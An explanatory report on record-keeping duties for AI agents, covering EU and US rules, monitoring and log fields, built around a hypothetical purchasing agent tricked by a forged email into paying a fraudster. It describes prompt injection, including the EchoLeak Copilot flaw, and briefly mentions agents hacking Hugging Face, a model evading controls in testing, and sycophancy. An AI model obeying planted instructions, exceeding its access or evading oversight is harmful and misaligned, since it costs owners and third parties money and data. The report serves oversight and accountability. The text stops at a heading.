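# Mandatory logging of AI agents' actions: what is kept, who may read it, and whether it makes people less candid

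## What is an agent's log, and why require one?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as email, a web browser, a database or a command line. Its activity log is an automatic record of its inputs, outputs and tool calls. Many agents already produce some form of log because their engineers need it to find faults. Since about 2024, researchers, standards bodies and legislators have argued over whether organisations that run agents should have to keep these logs, how much they should keep, and for whose use. The European Union's AI Act includes a logging requirement for systems it classes as high-risk.

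### What an agent does, and who stands around it

Most current agents are built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions. The scaffolding gives the model an instruction and some background material. The model writes out its working, known as the reasoning trace, and then either an answer or a request to use a tool. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result, any of which may come from a stranger, to the model's next input. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that an agent may fetch fresh data and context many times within one task.

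A hypothetical furniture maker with sixty staff has given an agent access to its purchasing mailbox, supplier database and bank account, with a standing instruction to pay any invoice under €10,000 without asking. One morning the firm receives a forged email, apparently from its timber supplier, with new bank details. The agent reads the email, overwrites the account number in the database, matches the next timber invoice and pays €8,400 to a company that has never sold the firm anything. Three weeks later the real supplier calls to ask why it hasn't been paid.

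The story is plausible. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents and found six business platforms whose agents, once running, respond to events such as a new email with no human involvement during the task. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) discuss EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot give away confidential data without the recipient doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

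Several parties have a stake in what the purchasing agent did. The developer makes the model or the agent. The two often come from different companies, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The furniture maker is the operator, which puts the agent to work. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". The purchasing clerk who wrote the standing instruction is a user. The bank and the mail host are tool providers. The timber supplier is an affected person, who has no contract covering the agent and cannot observe it.

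Each of them sees a different part of the event. The bank sees a payment order with valid credentials but not the email. The developer may hold the model's inputs and outputs, unless it has agreed to zero data retention, a contract under which it stores neither after processing. Contracts also partly determine who keeps what. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) gives one possible division, in which the developer maintains the logs and the operator manages the prompts. The supplier sees only an unpaid invoice, and outsiders often seem to be in this position. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined a collection of agent systems and their documentation, and found several that had detailed technical traces but no equivalent record for the person whose account or transaction had changed.

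### Watching, recording and reporting

The furniture maker could watch the agent live, keep a record of what it did, or tell someone outside the firm when it goes wrong, and could do any one of these without the others. People arguing about oversight tend to conflate them.

A live monitor checks the agent's activity as it happens and can interrupt it. A monitor with a rule against paying any account number less than a day old would have held the €8,400 until the clerk confirmed it, and it would not have needed to store anything. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares live monitoring to a messaging service's filter that immediately deletes harmful messages, which is separate from keeping the chat history. At the time, some cloud companies already sold language models with abuse monitoring and no logging, although Google's "no logging" option still kept logs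 for 72 hours.

Live monitoring catches only what software can recognise in the moment, and it is hard to do at volume. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that no mature infrastructure for it exists. They also report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Better engineering may solve part of the problem. By their account, Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of live classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on what that check flagged.

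A log, by contrast, doesn't stop an agent from acting. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses the word to mean any record generated by the use of an AI system, including prompts, reasoning, tool responses and timestamps, and notes that the same scanning software can run on live activity or stored logs. At the furniture maker, the money is gone by the time anyone opens the log. People can still use it to explain what happened, and sometimes to find a pattern that a live monitor can look for next time.

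Reporting means telling someone outside the firm what happened, and it is separate from logging. The furniture maker could tell its bank, the supplier or an authority from the clerk's memory, without a log, or it could keep a perfect log and tell nobody. In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies published a list of voluntary practices for handling agent incidents, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes "Detect" and "Report" as separate stages in it. The list covers significant actions that nobody instructed, but it treats an action as instructed if an adversary prompted it. The payment to the false supplier would therefore probably not count as an incident, despite the loss. A proposal in Washington State focuses on the people affected. Riley (2026), in *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*, reports that the attorney general's office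 wants businesses to inform residents when an AI agent gains access to their personal information without authorisation. Without a log, a business might never learn of the access it would need to report.

### Reasons for compulsory records, and against

After the supplier calls, the furniture maker has to find out who paid. The bank's records show the firm's credentials, but if the clerk and the agent share a login, the records can't show which of them made the payment. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, shared or borrowed credentials make it impossible to tell what acted, for whom and with what authority. A log tied to the agent's own identity would show whether the agent made the payment.

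Knowing that the agent paid does not explain why. The forged email may be the whole cause, or the standing instruction may have been too loose, or the invoice-matching software may be faulty, and each problem has a different remedy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the manipulated material may exist only before or during the agent's run, so the evidence can disappear. Ezell and colleagues observe that public advisories on EchoLeak described what the flaw did but left out the details that would show how and why the agent complied. They say investigators would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences to diagnose it properly.

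Logs are also useful before any harm occurs. An auditor could check whether the purchasing agent had been changing account numbers based on emails for months without any safeguard. Researchers want logs from many firms because some effects show only in aggregate. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias becomes visible only across many decisions or many companies. Public databases of AI incidents are little help because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, they draw on news reports and voluntary submissions and do not contain activity logs.

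The usefulness of logs does not by itself justify requiring them by law, since a prudent firm would keep one for its own protection. The argument for a legal requirement is that a missing log also harms other people, such as the timber supplier, who had no say in the settings. Srikumar and Nguyen say that firms currently choose what to monitor according to their engineering budgets rather than the risk of the deployment. Chan and colleagues also cite precedents in the US rules on flight recorders and on the books that securities brokers must keep.

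Privacy is probably the weightiest objection. The purchasing mailbox contains other firms' prices and will eventually include a colleague's sick note, and a full log copies all of it. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents becomes close to information about their users, and is easier to collect because the activity passes through a few companies. Removing names offers only limited protection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from data that organisations had pseudonymised or aggregated.

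Cost is another concern. Srikumar and Nguyen imagine a bank that uses agents to take on new clients and logs every model call, reasoning step and tool use. They argue that storing and processing all this data becomes impractical, and that other companies hold much of it anyway. They recommend logging at a sensible level of detail and watching high-stakes deployments most closely, so an agent that checks loan applications would get more scrutiny than one that summarises meetings. Chan and colleagues also tie the detail of a log to the risk of the activity. Cost and privacy are therefore mostly arguments about how much to record and who may see it.

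A different kind of objection is legal, since a log may be used as evidence against the firm that kept it. That risk is growing. In October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into parts of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would expose builders and operators of agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking by those agents. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's account of the bill, adds that one large developer's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The furniture maker's log could prove that it had set sensible limits, but it could also prove that the clerk had dismissed three earlier warnings.

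The last objection follows from that one. People who expect a hostile reader may become guarded, and the logging requirement then makes the record less complete. This is harder to fix by adjusting the level of detail in the log, because people hold back before anything is logged.

### The 2024 proposal and what followed

Chan and colleagues set out the most systematic early scheme for what they called visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They examined three ways to get it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

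An identifier shows other parties that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It might be a watermark on an image or a short header on a request to a bank's software. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. It can also link to an "agent card" listing details such as the agent's permissions, its tools, past incidents and the people responsible for it. If the furniture maker's payment order had carried an identifier, the bank could have asked a person to confirm the payment before sending money to a new account.

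They suggested that the monitor pause a suspicious action until the user approves it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. Monitors could also combine signals from many agents to detect problems such as price collusion, which takes more than one agent. They wanted logs from both the tool providers and the "deployer", meaning whoever runs the system and serves it to users. In the invented case, the deployer might be a software vendor and not the furniture maker. An investigator can also compare records kept by separate companies.

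Chan and colleagues discuss at length how anyone could avoid the scheme by downloading an open model and running it on their own machines, without a deployer. Cloud companies could look for large deployments of such models, and tool providers could turn away agents that carry no identifier. But both remedies would give power to a few firms, and users might have to choose among a few approved agents with invasive logging. Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate implementation, but suggested voluntary standards as one way to learn where the measures work.

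What exists since then is patchy. The index that Staufer and colleagues compiled describes 30 agents as of the end of 2025:

| Measure | What the 30 agents offered |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | 7 published stable identifying details that websites can verify; 6 presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser; 1, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically |
| Disclosure to users or third parties | 21 had no documented default |
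| Traces of what the agent did | 10 gave detailed traces with visible reasoning; 6 gave summarised reasoning |
| Usage monitoring for the customer | 12 offered none, or only a notice on reaching a usage limit |

These counts come from public documents and correspondence. Only four developers sent substantive comments, so some agents may do more than their documentation shows. Even so, most of the 30 agents had no documented way for outsiders to tell they were dealing with an agent.

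Standards for agent logging have moved faster than products. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats logging the whole chain of execution and giving each running copy of an agent an identity as foundational controls. It notes that AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires such logging. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent. In October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) presented NIST's ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, they include a trail that the agent cannot alter and that is tamper-evident, meaning any later change would show. NIST concedes that current technology does not fully meet all ten.

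### Three parts of candour

Candour is the willingness to write down, say and report what happened, including what reflects badly on oneself. A duty to log agents' actions could affect candour in three places, possibly in different directions.

Mandatory logging may change what people write to and about agents. A clerk might tell an agent to "pay the timber people fast, we were late again last month", and an investigator could learn from this that the firm had paid its supplier late more than once. A clerk who expects a lawyer to read the log may instead write "process invoices promptly". The log would be just as complete but much less informative, and a statute can do little about that.

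Another is what people choose to keep. The furniture maker can switch off detailed traces, shorten the retention period (how long it holds a log before deleting it), buy a service with zero data retention, or settle awkward matters by phone. Unclear rules leave room for such choices. In *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), lawyers and a record-keeping specialist describe businesses in finance and other regulated industries struggling to tell when chatbot exchanges and agent activity become records they must retain.

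The third is what people report to the bank, the supplier, a regulator or a public database. Near misses show most clearly why these reports matter. If the clerk had noticed the changed account number and stopped the payment, nobody would have lost anything, and without a report nobody outside the firm would have known. But the next firm to receive the same forged email would have had good reason to want to know.

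The word "candid" fits an AI model only loosely. For an agent, the comparable question is whether its reasoning trace still shows what led to an action once developers read the trace and train the model on what they find.

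## What does the law already require?

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires every organisation that runs an AI agent to keep a record of what the agent did. The EU comes closer with its AI Act, which contains three logging duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These duties start to apply in December 2027. US federal law has no equivalent, although two bills before Congress would introduce agent logs in some form. Older rules on securities firms, health data and computer networks already cover some agents incidentally, because they apply whether a person or a program does the work.

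### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, a Help Net Security article by a developer of log-signing software, "automatic" means that handwritten documentation does not meet the requirement, and "lifetime" runs from deployment until the system goes out of service.

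The logs must help people notice when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially since its assessment, help the developer monitor the product after release, and help the operator supervise it in use. Article 13 also requires developers to explain to operators how to collect and interpret the logs.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep a system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) gives operators the same duty. Other EU or national law can set a different period, and Article 19 mentions data-protection law in particular. A bank that counts as a developer keeps the logs with the documents that financial-services law already requires of it.

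Article 12 requires the developer to build in logging, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep the logs, but there is a small gap because none of the three explicitly requires the operator to leave logging on. Another part of Article 26 helps by requiring operators to follow the developer's instructions for use. An operator must therefore keep logging on if the instructions require it, but its position is less clear if the developer presents logging as an optional setting.

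The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date given in Help Net Security's article, which was published before the postponement. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Article 111 also exempts most systems already on the market before those dates, until their design changes significantly. Agents may not keep this exemption for long, because developers update them often.

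For a large company, the maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, Article 99(6) sets the maximum at the lower of the two, though Help Net Security applies the higher one to firms of every size.

### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 requires specific log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a police system that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

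No such list exists for an agent that filters job applications. Its developer has to decide whether intermediate prompts, tool calls and reasoning traces are events "relevant" to spotting a risk. On a lenient reading, it might be enough to log only the name and time of each tool call. That log would show that the agent rejected an applicant at 10:42, but not the text it was responding to. Technical standards may eventually settle the matter, but the European and international drafts were both unfinished when Help Net Security's article appeared.

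The Act also never mentions AI agents by name. This probably has limited effect, because most agents easily fit its definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs, including decisions, can influence "physical or virtual environments". The omission matters more when several agents share a task. If a recruitment agent passes a background check to another company's agent, each company may hold only part of the record, and Articles 12 and 19 do not require anyone to combine the parts.

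Developers and operators have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a vendor hosts a recruitment agent on its own servers and gives the employer a dashboard, the vendor holds the prompts and tool calls, so it has most of the duty. The employer must still keep whatever the vendor's software lets it hold, and it would have most of the duty if it ran the agent on its own machines.

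In either arrangement, these articles do not cover the tool providers' logs that Chan and colleagues wanted, such as the mail host's or the job board's, because the high-risk system does not generate them.

Zero data retention makes it harder to say who controls the logs. The company behind the underlying language model usually isn't the "provider" of the high-risk system. Help Net Security explains that a general-purpose model does not itself become high-risk, and that the company building a high-risk system on top of it takes on the high-risk duties. That company would need to record the prompts and answers itself, since it could not recover them from the model company later. It couldn't sell a recruitment agent with no logging capability, because Article 12 would still apply. But the Act leaves room for dispute over a firm that designs its contracts so that someone else, or nobody, controls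 the detailed logs.

### The purchasing agent under the Act

The furniture maker's agent easily meets the definition of an AI system because it works with some autonomy and its decisions change a supplier database and a bank balance. Whether it is high-risk depends mainly on the list in Annex III. Help Net Security's examples from that list include scoring credit applications, filtering CVs, deciding who gets healthcare benefits, pricing insurance and triaging emergency calls.

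The agent is almost certainly not high-risk, because paying a timber supplier is not on the list and software for purchasing is not a safety component of a regulated product. Neither the furniture maker nor its vendor would have to log anything under Articles 12, 19 or 26, even after December 2027. After the €8,400 payment, the investigators would have only the records that the companies chose to keep or that some other law required.

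This result follows from the purpose of the Act, whose high-risk category mainly covers product safety and decisions that affect people's access to things such as work, credit and public services. The power to spend money doesn't count by itself, which is odd if the concern is what agents can do with tools. An agent that can pay out €10,000 without asking falls outside the logging duties, while one that only ranks CVs may fall inside them.

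Job applications also arrive by email, so the clerk might ask the purchasing agent to sort the candidates for a workshop post. That small change in use could alter the answer, because Annex III covers recruitment. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, but according to Help Net Security, that exemption is hard to claim for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results by itself.

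If the vendor had sold the agent for purchasing only, then under Article 25 the furniture maker could count as the provider and have more than an operator's duties, because it had changed the system's purpose and made it high-risk. It would have to make sure that the system met Article 12, although it had not designed the software and might be unable to change its logging. The clerk could cause this with a one-line instruction, without anyone at the firm noticing that the firm's legal duties had changed.

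The Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activity, so a clerk who uses an agent for the family's shopping has no duty to keep its logs.

### US federal law

In the United States, a company may be legally responsible for what its agent did even if it had no general duty to record it. Dickinson Wright notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as the instrument of the person using it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software to make a binding contract that no human has reviewed. A furniture maker whose agent ordered ten times the timber it needed might well have to pay for it. Neither rule would require the firm to keep the prompts and tool calls that could explain the mistake.

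Duties to disclose are narrow too. CNA reported in September 2026 that no single federal law was aimed at companies developing highly capable AI, and that they had no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models that had not yet caused concrete harm. A company that caught a model evading its controls during a test might therefore have no clear obligation to tell anyone.

More general rules apply once certain kinds of harm occur. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people after breaches that expose certain personal information, though the details differ.

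A duty to disclose breaches does not require a firm to record every action that might later turn out to be part of one, so a firm with poor records could honestly conclude it had nothing to disclose.

### State laws on frontier developers

Some states have gone further than Congress, but their laws mainly cover the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CNA, it requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to disclose how they assess certain severe risks, including models escaping human control or helping someone develop a biological weapon. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

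SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that removes sensitive passages from its published safety documents must keep the full version for five years, but this requirement does not cover activity logs.

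New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both address safety at the developers of advanced models. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Neither an incident report nor an audit can replace an activity log. A developer writes an incident report after an event that it has recognised as serious, and chooses what to include. An auditor may check that a company follows its safety procedures without reconstructing any particular task.

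The furniture maker falls outside this kind of law because it used a model but did not build one, and because its €8,400 loss is far too small. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Agents could cause many losses the size of the furniture maker's without coming near that threshold.

### Bills in Congress

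Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the most specific federal proposal on agent logs. Warner released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending before the Senate commerce committee.

The bill is mostly about competition and consumer protection. It would let people authorise agents to shop, post or manage accounts for them on large online platforms, which the draft defines as those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The platforms would have to admit these agents on fair terms. In return, whoever offers or runs an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and make sure the agent met certain duties towards its user.

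The discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require an agent to "maintain real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf". The user could ask to see these records. The user could also tell the agent to delete them, which would end its duty to produce them. The clause sets no minimum retention period. It covers only actions, so a record could show that the agent bought a €900 chair but not the web page that led it to do so. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the records required by the introduced bill as "auditable", and both versions would have NIST work on technical standards for such records.

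In some ways the draft is stricter than the EU Act. A person who runs an agent for their own benefit would count as its provider, so someone who downloads an open model would still have the duty. The FTC might struggle to enforce it against people running agents on their own laptops. Companies could not remove the duty through their terms of service. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

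However, Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with the platform as if they were the user. It assumes that agents will use a separate interface. The bill might therefore not cover agents that pass for an ordinary browser, like some in the index by Staufer and colleagues.

The bill would not suit the purchasing agent well even if the furniture maker were American. Its mail host might have 50 million customers, but its bank might not, and the bill is designed for consumers. The log would also be of limited use to the timber supplier, because the duty is to show records to the user, who could already have had them deleted.

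Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* reports that Senator Warner wrote to the Treasury Secretary asking how existing law allocates losses from agents' mistakes and fraud, and what protection consumers have when fraudsters manipulate an agent. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the draft bill leaves open who bears such losses.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which is closer to a logging rule for ordinary operators. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reports that it would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that deploy agents, covering tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and ways of verifying those actions. The bill also calls for a continuous, machine-readable inventory of an organisation's agents.

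For most organisations, including a furniture maker, these standards would be voluntary. The bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them, and federal civilian agencies would apply them in their own security programmes. The standards could still have a wide effect if contractors required their suppliers to meet them too. Several technology companies and trade groups support the bill, but Sabin notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this session of Congress.

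As MeriTalk describes it, the Hawley-Murphy bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would impose liability but no record-keeping duty. It would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, to operators that knowingly run an agent which recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

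Both tests would depend largely on what a company knew, so any logs it had kept would probably become evidence. When Dickinson Wright discussed the bill in November 2026, it had not passed, and there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents.

Other federal proposals concern testing or incident reports. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) includes a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, modelled on the one in aviation. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain powerful models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The bill would not produce a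 record of what customers' agents do after release.

### Older rules that also reach agents

Some organisations already have to keep records of their AI agents' work because of the business they are in. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep communications about their business for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. If an agent emails a client about a trade, the firm has to keep the email just as it would an employee's.

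The firm's obligations for the text behind that email are less clear. The agent may have written three drafts, consulted another program and produced two pages of reasoning. Some of that could count as an internal communication, and some could be closer to a calculation that nobody sent. This is one reason for the uncertainty that Diana and colleagues describe among regulated businesses.

In the US, the security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, insurers and many of their contractors to have "audit controls", mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. These controls would cover an agent that opens patient files. Required documentation must be kept for six years, but the rule does not state plainly that this includes every raw access log.

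China's Cybersecurity Law applies more broadly. It requires network operators to monitor and record the operation of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Network operators include network owners, administrators and service providers, so an ordinary business with its own systems may qualify. If a Chinese furniture maker's AI agent connected to a bank, the network log might show the connection.

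None of these rules was written to explain an agent's behaviour. A hospital's access log might show that an agent opened 400 patient files in an hour but omit the instruction that set it off. A network log could show a connection to a bank but not the forged email that prompted it. These logs can establish that something happened, and sometimes which account did it, which is much better than having no record when an operator disputes the facts.

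Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what their agents can do, make particular people accountable for them, and monitor them after deployment. It is voluntary, so a firm that keeps no log does not break the law by ignoring it. Unlike the logging articles of the EU Act, though, its advice would apply to the purchasing agent whether or not paying invoices counts as high-risk.

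### Who must log what, and from when

| Rule | Who | What | How long | Start or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Developers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic recording of events | Throughout the system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Developers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs under their control | At least six months | Same dates |
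| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Operators of high-risk systems | Keep the logs under their control | At least six months | Same dates |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents; no general log of agents' actions | Five years for full versions of redacted safety documents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Not a rule on activity logs | 1 January 2027 |
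| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Keep business communications, including those an agent sends | At least three years | In force |
| HIPAA security rule | US hospitals, insurers and many contractors | Record activity in systems with electronic health data | No explicit period for raw logs | In force |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Record network operation and security incidents | At least six months | In force since 2017 |
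| AI AGENT Act (US) | Providers of consumer agents | Keep real-time records of actions | No minimum in the draft's clause; users can order deletion | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Organisations that deploy agents; voluntary for most | Follow NIST standards that include tamper-proof logs | Would depend on the standards | Bill, announced September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Operators and developers | Liability for hacking; no logging duty in MeriTalk's account | None | Bill, announced October 2026 |
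| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Monitor agents after deployment | No statutory period | Voluntary, January 2026 |

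## What must a log contain to show what an agent did?

Few laws list the fields that an agent's log must have, so developers and operators mostly decide what to record. They can sensibly start with what an investigator would ask. After the timber supplier's call, someone at the furniture maker has to find out what instructions the agent had, what it read, what it did and what changed as a result. They also need to know who had authorised the payment, and which version of the model and its settings was running. A good log would contain all of this information, so the investigator wouldn't have to rely on the clerk's memory.

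### From questions to fields

The agent has at least two layers of instructions, the clerk's standing instruction and the system prompt, which the developer or vendor writes and the scaffolding adds to every task. Ezell and colleagues ask developers and operators to keep both. They give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025, after a change to its system prompt, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who had only the users' questions could not have explained those answers.

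To show what the agent read, the log must contain the text itself. A subject line or a link isn't enough, because an email can have hidden instructions in its body and a web page can change after the agent reads it.

A log entry for an action needs the tool's name, the values the agent sent to it (the arguments) and the tool's reply. Ezell and colleagues would also keep failed attempts, error messages and how the agent gained access, for example with the user's credentials or through an account it had created.

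A log needs separate fields for the effects of an action. Ezell and colleagues ask for the tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it. They mention an agent that had remote access to its user's computer, made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. A list of the agent's commands would help explain the damage, but someone repairing the computer would also want to know how it was set up beforehand.

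Versions are hard to record. Ezell and colleagues want logs to include the exact version of the model and the surrounding system, a history of changes to each, and settings such as the random seed, so that investigators can try to rerun the event. Even the developer may struggle to find the cause of a failure. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

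The model's name also doesn't show what rules the agent ran under. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes that each run's record identify the versions of the tool definitions, the approval step and the policy that decides which actions may proceed. If the furniture maker's vendor had switched off a warning about new bank accounts the week before, the model's version number would not show it.

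Ezell and colleagues recommend a separate log for each component for a similar reason. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because its scaffolding passed on only some of the error messages. The failure would look like the model's mistake in the model's own log.

### The record of an €8,400 payment

Suppose the genuine timber invoice arrives two days after the forged email. The table gives an invented record of what the purchasing agent did and, for each entry, what a reader couldn't learn if it were missing.

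| Entry | Contents | What investigators can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00, session starts | Versions of the model, software, system prompt and approval rules; list of available tools | Whether a recent update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Monday 09:00, instructions loaded | The standing instruction to pay invoices under €10,000, its author and its date | Whether the agent went beyond its instructions |
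| Monday 09:12, email read | Full text, sending address and technical headers | Whether the new account number came from a stranger or the agent made it up |
| Monday 09:12, reasoning | "Supplier has changed banks. Update before next invoice." | Whether the agent's text mentions any check on the sender |
| Monday 09:13, database changed | Old and new account numbers, login used, database's reply | Who changed the number, and what it was before |
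| Wednesday 10:40, invoice read | Supplier, amount, order number | Whether the firm really owed €8,400 |
| Wednesday 10:41, database read | Account number returned, version of the supplier's entry | How Monday's email led to Wednesday's payment |
| Wednesday 10:41, payment ordered | Amount, recipient's account, login, instruction relied on | Where the agent sent the money, and under what claimed authority |
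| Wednesday 10:41, bank replies | Acceptance and payment reference | Whether the bank accepted the order |

An engineer would probably be most tempted to leave out the Wednesday database read, since agents look things up constantly. Without it, Wednesday's session looks faultless, because the agent received a real invoice for an amount below its limit and paid it. An investigator who examined only the day of the payment might clear the agent and suspect the bank.

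Investigators also have to be able to match the entries to other companies' records. A shared reference number for the payment would let them find the same event in the bank's log. Timestamps alone may not be enough, because clocks on separate systems can be out of sync, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out.

In the same paper, Ezell and colleagues write that when an agent operates a website through a browser, its log may record a click on a region of the page when the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve". They add that browser snapshots may not show what the user or agent agreed to in an earlier session. Some evidence, such as browser settings and account permissions, may exist only on the user's side, so they suggest that developers ask users to supply it voluntarily.

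### Why a list of tool calls can't show permission

Even with every entry in the table, the log doesn't show whether the agent had permission to make the payment. The clerk had allowed the agent to pay invoices under €10,000, and this was a genuine invoice for €8,400. The instruction did not mention changing account numbers. The agent's login let it edit the database, but that doesn't prove it had permission to change the account number.

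*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether it is allowed. It recommends separately tracing who passed authority to whom and where the content behind an action came from. At the furniture maker, authority passed from the clerk to the agent, which looks normal, but the account number came from a stranger who had no authority to change it. An investigator has to compare the two traces to see the fault.

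Zhao considers a similar problem at an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its written policy is more precise. Each email with an attachment requires a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate server. A person must approve the grant beforehand, and the grant must name the recipient and identify the attachment.

One email met the policy. The server's log shows that a user approved a grant for it at 10:02:11. The mail gateway delivered the matching attachment to the named recipient four seconds later.

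For another email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server's log has no grant for it. If the server's log is complete, sending the email broke the policy and the firm's claim is false. The click doesn't show what the user meant to approve.

For another email, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, and the agent's record had no reference number. Zhao argues that an auditor should report this case as undecidable, since a missing record of approval doesn't prove that nobody approved. The lost log is a separate failing. Zhao invented these records for teaching and did not run an agent, so the case illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

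The approach would help the furniture maker only if its permissions were specific enough. A grant that named the supplier's real account number would have made Wednesday's fraudulent payment plainly unauthorised, but one that set only a €10,000 limit would have covered it.

The log must also keep the details that the rule depends on. Zhao examines a September 2026 draft on agents' identity from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient. In a log with only those fields, a payment to the timber supplier and one to the fraudster could look identical.

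### Memory and delegation

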